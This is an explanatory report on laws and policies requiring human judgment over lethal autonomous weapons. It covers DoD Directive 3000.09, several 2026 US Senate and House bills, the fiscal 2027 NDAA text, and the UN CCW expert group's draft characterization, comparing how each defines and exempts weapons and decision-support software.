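# Laws requiring human control over AI in lethal military decisions: US bills, national policies and the United Nations talks

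## Autonomous weapons and the kinds of rules that govern them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Such weapons predate modern AI. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has mounted on its ships since 1980, can track an incoming missile and open fire on it faster than a sailor could aim. Newer software can recognize vehicles and people in ordinary camera footage, so a small drone can now select and attack targets over a town, where the objects in view are far more varied and many are civilian.

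Armed forces also use AI in decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets but do not themselves fire. Just Security, citing a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that the US military used one such system, Maven, during the 2019 raid in which the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died.

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The version now in force is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the first major update according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) by Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text. The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many other states and campaign groups want a stricter standard, called meaningful human control, but they have not agreed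 on a definition. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. In 2026, members of the US Congress introduced several bills that would turn parts of the American policy into law.

### The steps of an attack

Militaries divide an attack into steps, but they differ on how many there are and what to call them. This section uses five: detection, identification, selection, approval and firing. Suppose an army brigade is hunting a mobile missile launcher that has been firing from farmland near a village.

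When a surveillance drone films farmland, an analyst or software can search the video for objects under the trees. Software can also watch dozens of other feeds at the same time and mark every object that moves or gives off heat. This is detection, and automating it worries few people because a mark on a screen does no harm by itself.

The next step is to identify the object. An analyst compares the shape with photographs, looks for matching radio traffic and may ask for a second pass at lower altitude. A recognition program compares the image with patterns it learned from labelled examples, and returns a label with a score. Somebody must choose the score above which the program raises an alert. That choice matters a good deal because launchers are rare, so even a low error rate on other vehicles can make most alerts false. In an invented example, a thousand vehicles pass under the drone,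 and ten of them are launchers. The program catches nine of the ten, and mistakes 2 per cent of the other 990 vehicles for launchers. It then raises about 29 alerts, of which about 20, or roughly two-thirds, are for ordinary vehicles such as farm trucks.

Selection is the decision about which object to target. A staff officer can make it by weighing threats against the available weapons. A decision-support system can rank potential targets, match each to a weapon and estimate how many people are nearby. US policy distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons mainly by who controls this decision. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator keeps control over the choice of target, even when software finds, tracks and identifies potential targets, points them out to the operator, prioritizes the selected ones, times the shot and guides the munition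 to the target.

A commander with the authority to order the strike then approves it, often with a military lawyer at hand. Software can assemble the file the commander reads, but it cannot hold the commander's authority. It can, however, change what the commander approves. With a remotely piloted drone, the commander approves a strike on a specific launcher. With an autonomous drone, the commander might decide at nine in the morning that it may attack any launcher of a certain type inside a ten-kilometre square until noon. If the drone finds one at 11:40, the software selects it as the target and nobody approves that particular strike.

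The last step is firing, which either a person or software can trigger. After launch, the munition may guide itself with its own seeker for the final seconds, or it may circle for an hour while it searches. If a school bus pulls up beside the target, an operator can call off the strike only if the radio link still works. Enemy jamming often cuts that link, which is one of the main military arguments for autonomy, because a drone that needs permission by radio is useless once the radio fails. Jamming is also an argument against autonomy, since nobody can recall a drone that carries on after losing its link.

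### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about autonomous weapons often sort them by the human's place in "the loop", the repeating cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human *in* the loop, a drone that finds a launcher does not fire until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, the drone fires unless a person watching stops it. The usual example is Phalanx in its automatic mode, with a crew watching. A human is *out of* the loop when the drone fires and nobody can intervene, either because the link is down or because the designers never provided one. A common example is the Israeli Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and dives into one when it finds it.

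Directive 3000.09 does not use these phrases. Its nearest equivalent to a human on the loop is the "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", whose operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The directive still classes such a weapon as autonomous. US policy has no general requirement for a human in the loop, although public commentators often assume that it has one.

The phrases also describe only one step of an attack, usually the last, and a person can be in the loop at that step without taking part in the others. An officer who approves a target from a ranked list is in the loop for approval, but software has already detected and identified the targets and done most of the selection.

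The American bills use these phrases loosely. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, describes a ban on autonomous weapons that kill "without human authorization", which sounds like a human in the loop. But the operative clause of her bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), forbids lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", and a person on the loop could arguably supply both. A House bill of 17 July 2026 is similarly loose. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), its sponsors, Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Jacobs, want every strike that is meant to kill to have "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop". The bill's wording, quoted in Axios's *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight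 of AI weapons*, is "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". On a plain reading of the "or", oversight alone would be enough.

### Three duties in the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, already governs every attack in war, including attacks with autonomous weapons. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out the rules on attacks most fully. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It accepts the three duties that matter here as binding customary law, but disputes some of the protocol's details.

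*Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects. The brigade may strike the launcher, but not the tractor in the next field.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. If the launcher is parked against the wall of a full school, bombing it may be unlawful even though the launcher is a lawful target.

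*Precautions* are the feasible steps attackers must take to check the target and spare civilians. If the brigade would not lose the launcher by waiting an hour for the children to go home, it must wait.

A good recognition program may tell a launcher from a tractor better than a tired analyst does, at least in conditions that resemble its training data. Proportionality is harder for software to judge, because it requires comparing civilian lives with military advantage, and no sensor measures military advantage or how much civilian loss it would justify. Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that the commander makes this comparison beforehand, when setting the area, the hours and the kind of target, so the software does not have to. That argument depends largely on whether the commander's judgment still holds when the weapon strikes. It probably does in an empty stretch of sea, but near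 a village it may be out of date within minutes, for example if a school bus arrives.

The duties bind only people and states, so a drone that destroys the tractor has not itself broken the law. The legal question is whether the people who launched it, and the state they serve, met their duties. Directive 3000.09 likewise requires "Persons who authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" the weapons to act with care and within the law of war.

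### Whom each kind of rule binds, and who can change it

Existing law does not specify how much of an attack a person must handle personally. Governments are trying to fill that gap with rules that vary widely in strength.

A *department directive* is a ministry's internal order. Directive 3000.09 binds the military services, the combatant commands and the other parts of the Department of Defense. It does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which lies outside the department, or any foreign army. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved the 2023 version, and her successors can replace it without a vote in Congress. President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the department to rewrite the directive, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

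A *statute* is a law that both chambers of Congress pass and the president signs, or that two-thirds of each chamber pass over a veto. It binds the department and its secretary, and only another statute can undo it. A bill binds nobody until it becomes law, no matter how many sponsors it has.

The difference between policy and statute took on some practical importance in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring companies that sell AI models to the department to accept "any lawful use" of them, according to Liang. Statutes, treaties and the Constitution determine what is lawful. If a limit exists only as department policy, the department can lift it, and the use it had ruled out then falls within "any lawful use" unless a law forbids it.

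A few words in a statute can also determine whether it refers to one version of a directive or to whichever version is current. Besides its ban, the AI Guardrails Act would require other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with Directive 3000.09 "dated January 25, 2023". On the natural reading, the 2023 text would remain the legal standard even after the department replaced it. The Beyer bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would instead add its own requirement to those in the directive "or any successor regulation". The department could then rewrite its guidance without changing the statutory requirement.

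The *National Defense Authorization Act* (NDAA) is also a statute. It sets US defence policy for a year at a time, although Congress also uses it to make permanent changes to title 10 of the United States Code, the body of law on the armed forces. Because Congress passes an NDAA every year, members attach proposals to it that would stall on their own. The December 2026 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), covers subjects ranging from armoured vehicles and submarines to water projects and a Fix Our Forests Act. The Defense Post noted in *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) that the text also keeps the name Department of Defense, although the current administration prefers Department of War.

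Military AI bills tend to move through Congress as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would amend title 10 directly. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put similar language, which only Congress could change once enacted, into its draft of the NDAA, along with large parts of Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). The House committee's draft that summer was less detailed, Liang found, and mostly told the Defense Department to update the directive itself, which would leave most of the content to the department.

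The strongest kind of rule between states is a *treaty*. It binds only the states that formally consent to it, and they can amend it only by the procedure they agreed on. They can usually also leave. Lithuania, for example, left the treaty banning cluster munitions in March 2025, six months after giving notice. A treaty applies to individual soldiers mainly through national laws and orders.

A *protocol* is a treaty attached to another treaty. The CCW consists of a short framework and five protocols on particular weapons, and each protocol binds only the parties that accept it. Protocol IV of 1995, for instance, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. A protocol on autonomous weapons could be added, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single party can block it.

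A *resolution* of the UN General Assembly needs only a majority to pass and, on a subject like this, is only a recommendation. (The UN Security Council can issue decisions that bind all members, but it has set no rules for autonomous weapons.) In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, but voting for it created no legal duty. A *political declaration* is a public promise among the governments that choose to endorse it. The United States launched one on military AI in February 2023, and more than fifty states have joined. Any of them could withdraw without breaking international law, though doing so might be embarrassing.

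### The instruments in December 2026

Of the main US and UN texts, only Directive 3000.09 is in force. The House passed its own version of the NDAA on 22 July 2026, and the Senate and House committees published a negotiated text on 8 December, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). The Defense Post called that text final, while Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) was more cautious. The text is not binding until it is enacted.

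The separate bills have made less progress. At the end of August, the tracking site Modern Action still listed Slotkin's bill as in committee. PolicySoup's *Provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* gave the same status for Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, whose official title begins with *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Another tracker page, PolicyRisk's *S4707*, gives the number of the Coons-Reed bill. Any of these bills not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

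The CCW parties met in Geneva from 16 November (Travers, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). They gave their experts two years to draw up rules but did not decide whether the rules would be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026). The experts' working draft is called the rolling text.

| Instrument | Date | Sponsor or author | Legal force | Status |
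|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | 25 January 2023 (first version 2012) | Department of Defense | Binding policy inside the department | In force; rewrite ordered 5 June 2026 |
| AI Guardrails Act, S. 4113 | 17 March 2026 | Sen. Elissa Slotkin | None unless enacted | In Senate committee at last record |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, S. 4656 | 2 June 2026 | Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand | None unless enacted | In Senate committee at last record |
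| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, S. 4682 | 4 June 2026 | Sen. Mark Kelly, with Rep. Suhas Subramanyam | None unless enacted | Referred to Senate committee; large parts entered the Senate committee's NDAA draft |
| HALO Act, S. 4697 | 8 June 2026 | Sen. Adam Schiff | None unless enacted | Introduced |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, S. 4707 | 8 June 2026 | Sens. Chris Coons and Jack Reed | None unless enacted | Introduced; similar language entered the Senate committee's NDAA draft |
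| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | 17 July 2026 | Reps. Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs | None unless enacted | Introduced in the House |
| NDAA for fiscal 2027 | Negotiated text of 8 December 2026 | House and Senate Armed Services Committees | Statute once enacted | Text public; not yet law |
| CCW rolling text | In revision since 2024 | Chair of the Group of Governmental Experts | None; a negotiating draft | Talks continue, with two years to produce rules |

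## Which weapons the rules cover

A rule on autonomous weapons applies only to systems that fit its definition, and one operation can involve several kinds of system. A brigade hunting a missile launcher may use a program at headquarters to rank possible targets, a drone to search farmland without radio contact, and a gun to shoot down whatever the enemy fires back. The American bills and the UN draft treat these systems differently, often because of a single verb or conjunction in their wording.

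### Selecting and engaging

The key words in Directive 3000.09's definition are "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) and Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) repeat that phrase word for word. Mark Kelly's bill changes only "an operator" to "a human operator". The extra word probably makes no difference because, as *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) points out, the directive already defines an operator as a person. Like the directive, the Gillibrand and Beyer bills also cover weapons that a crew can override, so a manufacturer could not avoid the rules by adding a stop button.

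Which weapons the rules cover depends mostly on the meaning of "select". The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter piece based on Sari's paper, treats the ability to select a target without human intervention as the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. A heat-seeking missile steers itself after launch but is only semi-autonomous, because the pilot selected its target.

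It can be unclear whether a person has selected a target. A commander who sends a drone after the four launchers that left a depot this morning has chosen particular vehicles, whereas an order to attack any launcher of that model lets the software choose the vehicle. Adam Schiff's HALO Act, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), makes this distinction. Its "specific target group" can be a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, but not "a particular model of tank or aircraft".

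A drone that can carry out both orders counts as autonomous whichever one it receives, because the definitions depend on what a weapon can do. This matters more as autonomy becomes a software setting. Gillibrand's bill classes a weapon as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" as an autonomous one. The equivalent clause in the HALO Act depends on whether the weapon has the "capability" to function that way, so it would also cover a mode that the maker never meant anyone to use.

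Homing weapons that find their target after launch are close to the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. An operator may fire a missile towards a ship over the horizon, and the missile's seeker switches on only near the end of the flight. Under Gillibrand's bill, which follows the directive on this point, such a missile is semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen ship. A crew can reasonably expect that on open ocean, but much less so with a munition that circles over a town for an hour.

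The HALO Act has a broader definition than the others. It covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage targets" by itself, so any one of these abilities is enough. Read literally, this includes the heat-seeking missile, which engages targets without help. It also includes a weapon that only labels vehicles, although a later section exempts systems with the "sole purpose and outcome" of identifying potential targets. The missile has no such exemption, and it also fits the bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. The bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons from advance review only if they lack the capability to function as autonomous ones, so the overlap could subject every homing missile to that review, which the drafters presumably did not intend.

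Schiff's bill also applies its main duties to semi-autonomous weapons if they use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". A helicopter whose software points out vehicles to the gunner would be covered, even though the gunner chooses the target and fires.

Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act restricts lethal force by "autonomous weapon systems" without defining them. The next sentence cites the 2023 directive, so lawyers would probably use the directive's definition, but the bill doesn't require them to. A department that wanted more freedom could argue that a weapon with a human supervisor is not autonomous.

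Slotkin's bill does define artificial intelligence. Like those of Gillibrand, Schiff and Beyer, it uses the definition in a 2020 statute, which describes a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans have set. The definition affects whether her bill covers older weapons, because the bill limits uses of AI, while the directive applies to autonomous weapons whatever technology they contain. The computer in a Phalanx gun predicts where a missile will be and determines when to fire, so it probably meets the 2020 definition, though this is open to argument.

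### The characterization negotiated in Geneva

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts calls its definition a "characterization", partly because many delegations doubt they can agree on anything final. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The June 2026 version, quoted by the Lieber Institute, refers to intervention by "a human operating the system". By the group's last meeting on 4 September, "is capable of" had replaced "can" in the draft.

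The UN text and Schiff's HALO Act both use the verb "identify", but the bill's "or" makes identifying targets one more way for a weapon to be covered, while the UN text's "and" makes it an additional condition. If analysts label every vehicle on a digital map as enemy, friendly or civilian, and a drone then chooses among the enemy ones, a lawyer could argue that the drone identified nothing and so is not covered by the UN text. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from the campaign monitor Reaching Critical Will, records that the Chair put "identify" back into the draft and added a new subparagraph to address the concern that the word would narrow the scope.

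The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to close other gaps on the final evening by reading out his understanding of the paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the test is a system's capability, and that its purpose and primary function don't matter. Proposals to include purpose had failed. Ireland, for one, had called the phrase "designed to" a loophole in that week's debate, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

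States argued most closely over which weapons the paragraph excludes. It excludes a system if people have already determined the specific target, or "specific group of targets", that it will attack. Brazil, Pakistan, Ireland and New Zealand saw a risk in this. Ireland's delegate explained that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system runs and the further it travels. For example, if a commander selects four launchers in the morning, one may be next to a clinic by the afternoon. Brazil proposed adding words about the time and circumstances of the attack, and Germany, Ireland, Panama, Nigeria and New Zealand were open to the idea.

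Delegates even disagreed about where to put the word "specific". Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which would mean that a person had determined every target in the group. Its delegate argued that "a specific group of targets" might let the system pick individual targets from a broad category. Panama, Colombia and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wanted the change, while South Korea and Spain were content with the Chair's wording. The Chair, In den Bosch, kept his word order but said the group must be one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects to attack, he said, the system still falls within the characterization. This is very close to the HALO Act's distinction between a formation of tanks and a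 model of tank. It doesn't fully answer Bangladesh's objection, because a weapon could still choose which tank in the formation to hit.

States have also disagreed for a decade over the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* names China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among those that insist on it. Panama replied that the word has no basis in the law of armed conflict, which protects civilians from injury as well as death and also protects their property. The draft kept "lethal" in the name and added a subparagraph on effects. New Zealand understood this compromise to mean that a weapon must be capable of killing to be covered, but is still covered when a particular use only injures someone or destroys an object. South Korea still wanted the main sentence to include "with lethal force" or a reference to causing death. Several delegations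 feared that this would exclude a drone used only against empty vehicles.

The phrase "functionally integrated" determines whether a network can be a weapon. Suppose a server in a command post selects a target and sends the coordinates to a drone forty kilometres away, which attacks. The drone didn't select the target and the server has no warhead, but together they do everything that the characterization describes. The United States, supported by South Korea, proposed referring instead to components whose integrated functions enable the system to act. New Zealand was flexible on the wording, provided the text still covered weapons and components that "operate together".

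The experts adopted their final report by consensus, according to the chair of a later preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026), but this did not settle the definition. Turkey pointed out that the paragraph is "without prejudice to future understandings", and in November the CCW parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Any party can therefore reopen the terms "lethal", "specific" and "functionally integrated", or the exclusion.

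### What the American texts leave out

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber tools, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or systems that are not weapons. The HALO Act copies this list for most of its requirements. Excluding mines is odd, since a modern sea mine can detect a submarine and release a torpedo at it with nobody involved. Other rules govern mines, which may be why the directive excludes them. Gillibrand's bill has no such exclusion, so her ban would arguably cover such a mine.

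The directive also excuses some weapons from an extra review by senior officials, though its other rules still apply to them. These include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised guns that protect bases and crewed ships. Gillibrand's bill takes almost the same list and gives it a much bigger job. Section 6 would forbid the department to "develop, procure, field, or employ" any autonomous weapon system that does not fit one of the exceptions. The bill permits:

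- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that engage "materiel targets" for "local defense" against sudden or massed attacks, in order to protect staffed installations or crewed platforms;
- "Interception of surface-to-air missiles";
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets.

The Secretary of Defense would also have to certify matters such as legal review and testing for each excepted weapon. Read literally, this requirement includes even semi-autonomous weapons, which the ban does not cover, so the secretary would have to certify ordinary homing missiles. For any other autonomous weapon, the department would have to ask Congress to pass a joint resolution naming the system and its missions. The approval would expire after three years.

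"Local defense" means defending a "specifically defined geographic defensive area" or a high-value physical asset for a defined period. A destroyer that switches its gun to automatic while crossing a strait under missile threat clearly qualifies. The same gun on an uncrewed ship does not, because the exception protects only platforms with people on board. Both the directive and the HALO Act separately provide for defending uncrewed vessels, but Gillibrand left this out. It is less clear whether a missile battery guarding a city qualifies, because the city could be a defined area but is not obviously an "installation with personnel".

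The exception for intercepting surface-to-air missiles doesn't clearly solve that problem. Troops on the ground fire these missiles at aircraft, so a bomber would intercept them to protect itself. If the drafters meant interception *by* surface-to-air missiles, the exception would cover Patriot batteries, but the text doesn't say that.

A "materiel target" is a weapon, munition, military vehicle, vessel, aircraft, uncrewed system or other military object, and never "an individual". Attacks on materiel targets can still hurt people, because a fighter aircraft has a pilot and an attack boat has a crew. Under this definition, the destroyer's gun could lawfully fire on both in automatic mode, provided they were part of a sudden or massed attack and a supervisor could intervene, but it could not select a swimmer with a limpet mine, because the swimmer is an individual.

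Beyer's bill exempts missile defence much more simply. Its requirements do not apply to "a United States missile defense system", or to any other defence system designed to "intercept, deflect, or engage missiles, munitions, or other weapons" in use against the United States or its forces. The exemption covers the system however its crew uses it, so newer versions of Phalanx keep it even when they fire at small boats. The words "other weapons" could widen the exemption further. A launcher firing on American troops is a weapon in use against them, so the department could try to classify a drone that hunts launchers as a defence system. The text leaves room for that argument, though it is doubtful that it would succeed.

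The HALO Act's exemption depends on how a system is used. It covers systems "employed exclusively" against incoming munitions, and only if there is no time for a person to authorize each shot and no death or serious injury is reasonably foreseeable. A gun would qualify when firing at a missile but not when firing at a crewed boat. Exempt systems must still undergo the testing the bill requires. The clause also lists "unmanned aircraft systems" as a separate exempt item, which looks like a drafting mistake because, read literally, it exempts drones rather than defences against them.

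Kelly's bill has no such exemption. Its final section provides only that the bill does not prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision. A ship's gun used this way would remain lawful but would still have to meet the bill's design requirements.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

At the UN, a broad definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems does not imply a broad ban. Several delegations made this point when they argued for a wide characterization, Reaching Critical Will reported. Many states favour a two-tier approach, which Switzerland's delegate summed up on 3 September as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others". Under this approach, a ship's gun can count as a lethal autonomous weapon system without being banned.

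The least controversial weapons to ban are those that nobody could use lawfully, such as a swarm that cannot tell soldiers from farmers, released over farmland. The law of armed conflict already prohibits such weapons, so repeating the ban mainly adds clarity. Everything else would go into the regulated tier, with limits on, for example, targets, duration and area.

The ICRC, which has a special role as guardian of the law of armed conflict, proposed a stricter first tier of banned weapons in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to apply force against people. In the regulated tier, the ICRC would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

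The ICRC supports the ban on targeting people partly on the ethical ground that a machine process should not determine who dies. There is also a practical argument. A tank remains a military object even while its crew rests, but a soldier can become unlawful to attack within a second by dropping a rifle and raising both hands, or by collapsing from a wound, and software would have to recognize such changes every time. One objection is that the ban protects people unevenly. An autonomous weapon could attack a tank and kill the soldier inside, but it could not target a soldier walking beside the tank with an anti-tank missile, even though both soldiers are lawful targets and the second may be the greater danger.

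Gillibrand's bill comes close to the ICRC's position. Its exceptions for autonomous weapons cover only materiel targets and missiles, so a weapon that selects and attacks individual people would always need a resolution of Congress. But Congress could pass such a resolution, whereas a treaty ban would bind the United States until it left the treaty.

States have not agreed on the ICRC's proposal, and they also struggled to agree on milder language. On 3 September, the Chair deleted a paragraph that, by Austria's account, dealt with manufacturing among other issues. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the rest of the text as a basis for further work.

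### Three systems compared

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts Phalanx and Harpy-class loitering munitions among weapons that can already select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. The table compares one of each with a decision-support system. The Phalanx gun protects a crewed ship from incoming missiles in automatic mode while sailors watch. The loitering munition searches an area for a type of launcher and has no contact with its operator after launch. The decision-support system ranks targets on a server at headquarters, and an officer approves each target before another unit attacks it.

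| Instrument | Ship's gun | Loitering munition | Target-list software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, but no senior review | Yes, with senior review | No |
| Slotkin bill | Probably only the duty to follow the directive, since shooting down a missile is hardly lethal force | Yes, if "autonomous weapon system" has its usual meaning | No |
| Gillibrand bill | Yes; permitted as local defence if certified | Yes; banned unless Congress approves it | Yes, as high-consequence AI |
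| Kelly bill | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an "artificial intelligence capability" |
| HALO Act | Exempt from most duties, but not from testing | Yes | No, apart from reports to Congress |
| Beyer bill | Exempt | Yes | Yes, if a use of force involves it |
| UN characterization | Yes | Yes | No |

Every text covers the loitering munition, though Slotkin's bill does so only when read with the directive. Most of the definitions also include the gun, but exemptions then largely exclude it. Most definitions don't cover the software at all. It has no warhead, so it is not a weapon system in the usual sense, and the officer's approval counts as human intervention, which an autonomous weapon by definition lacks.

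Gillibrand's bill deals with this most directly. It would require the department to treat AI that supports lethal targeting decisions, expressly including "target recommendation for lethal operations", as a "high-consequence" application. A senior official would have to approve the software before deployment, but the ban on autonomous weapons would not apply to it.

Kelly's bill is worded more loosely. Its duties cover any autonomous weapon "or artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, acquires or operates. Taken literally, that includes a program for ordering spare parts, although duties about the use of force would hardly apply to it. The most useful part for target lists may be the incident register, where the department would have to record cases in which AI selected targets contrary to the commander's intent, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed".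 If the software nominated a school as a target and the officer rejected it, the department would still have to record the error.

Beyer's bill applies to any use of force "involving" an "artificial intelligence-enabled system", a term it does not define. The bill plainly covers a strike based on an AI-generated target list. It might also cover a strike because the aircraft's navigation software uses AI, or because an AI program translated an intercepted call. A later regulation could narrow the term sensibly, or so far that it excludes target lists.

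The HALO Act probably does not cover target-list software run at headquarters. The bill's verbs include "prioritize" and "recommend", which describe such software well, but they apply only to AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous *weapon system*, and the bill expressly excludes systems that are not weapons. The same recommendation program would therefore be covered in a helicopter's fire-control computer but not at headquarters. The department would still have to send Congress after-action reports on significant operational uses of AI, which could include the program's use at headquarters.

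Software that ranks targets can shape an attack more than a missile's seeker does, because it affects which people and buildings the officer approving the strike considers. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), a commentary on Beyer's bill, argues that human judgment cannot come down to "who clicks last". There is also a reasonable case for leaving such software out of a weapons rule. The officer already has duties under the law of armed conflict, and armies use computers at nearly every stage of planning, so a definition that covered every map and spreadsheet would create too much paperwork for reviewers.

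Under the narrower definitions, coverage depends on whether a person gives the final approval. If headquarters sends the software's target list to armed drones with no officer in between, the server and drones together can identify, select and engage targets, so the UN characterization covers them. If an officer must approve each target, it does not cover them, even if the officer takes only ten seconds to decide.

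## What a human must do before force is used

American and UN drafters agree that people must stay responsible for lethal force, but they require the human decision at different points. Some texts allow a commander to make every required judgment before launch. Others require that somebody still be able to stop the weapon, or check its target, shortly before it strikes. The difference matters a great deal for a munition that searches an area by itself, but very little when a person chooses every target and the radio link to the weapon works.

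### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The standard in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", applies mainly to the people who design and approve weapons, who must make sure that commanders and operators will be able to exercise such judgment. The directive sets less specific duties for people in the field. They must use the weapons with "appropriate care", and an ethical principle on AI requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment.

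The department wanted one phrase to fit very different weapons. In 2018 the United States told the UN experts that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon, and that the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. The captain of a destroyer exercises most of the judgment when deciding to switch the ship's gun to automatic. A pilot exercises it when choosing a ship and firing a missile that then steers itself. For a drone that searches farmland, the judgment lies in choosing the area, the hours and the type of target, and in estimating who else will be there.

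For the same reason, the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Its standard covers judgment over "the use of force", which can mean a whole mission. American officials also distinguish judgment from manual control. A sailor who aimed a gun at an incoming missile by hand would have more control over the gun but would probably miss. When the department issued the 2023 version, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

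Most of the directive's practical requirements are in its detailed provisions. A weapon must complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a six-hour search of 400 square kilometres would meet this requirement if the commander and operator intended it. The weapon's controls must also be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

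Critics object that nobody can tell from the directive which of those two commanders has exercised an appropriate level of judgment. Its glossary lists 17 terms, but "appropriate level of judgment" is not among them. Liang notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. The department can answer that senior officials decide what is appropriate when they review a weapon, before development and again before fielding. These reviews give the phrase some content, but the public seldom sees them, and future officials could apply a looser standard without changing the directive's wording.

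The rewrite that President Trump ordered in June may change this wording. In his memorandum, he set a 90-day deadline and told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version.

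### Supervision, intervention and fail-safes

U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act limits lethal force by autonomous weapons using the directive's phrase, with "and supervision" added. The Senate text does not define judgment or supervision, so it is unclear how much the addition would change.

Supervision could mean that a person watches the weapon and can stop it, which is roughly what the directive means by an "operator-supervised" weapon. Under that reading, Slotkin's bill would go well beyond the directive, because a munition that had lost contact with its operator could not use lethal force. But "appropriate levels of" can also apply to supervision, and the department could argue that for some weapons the appropriate level after launch is none. Slotkin seems to have expected some weapons to fail the test, since her waiver clause would otherwise be largely unnecessary.

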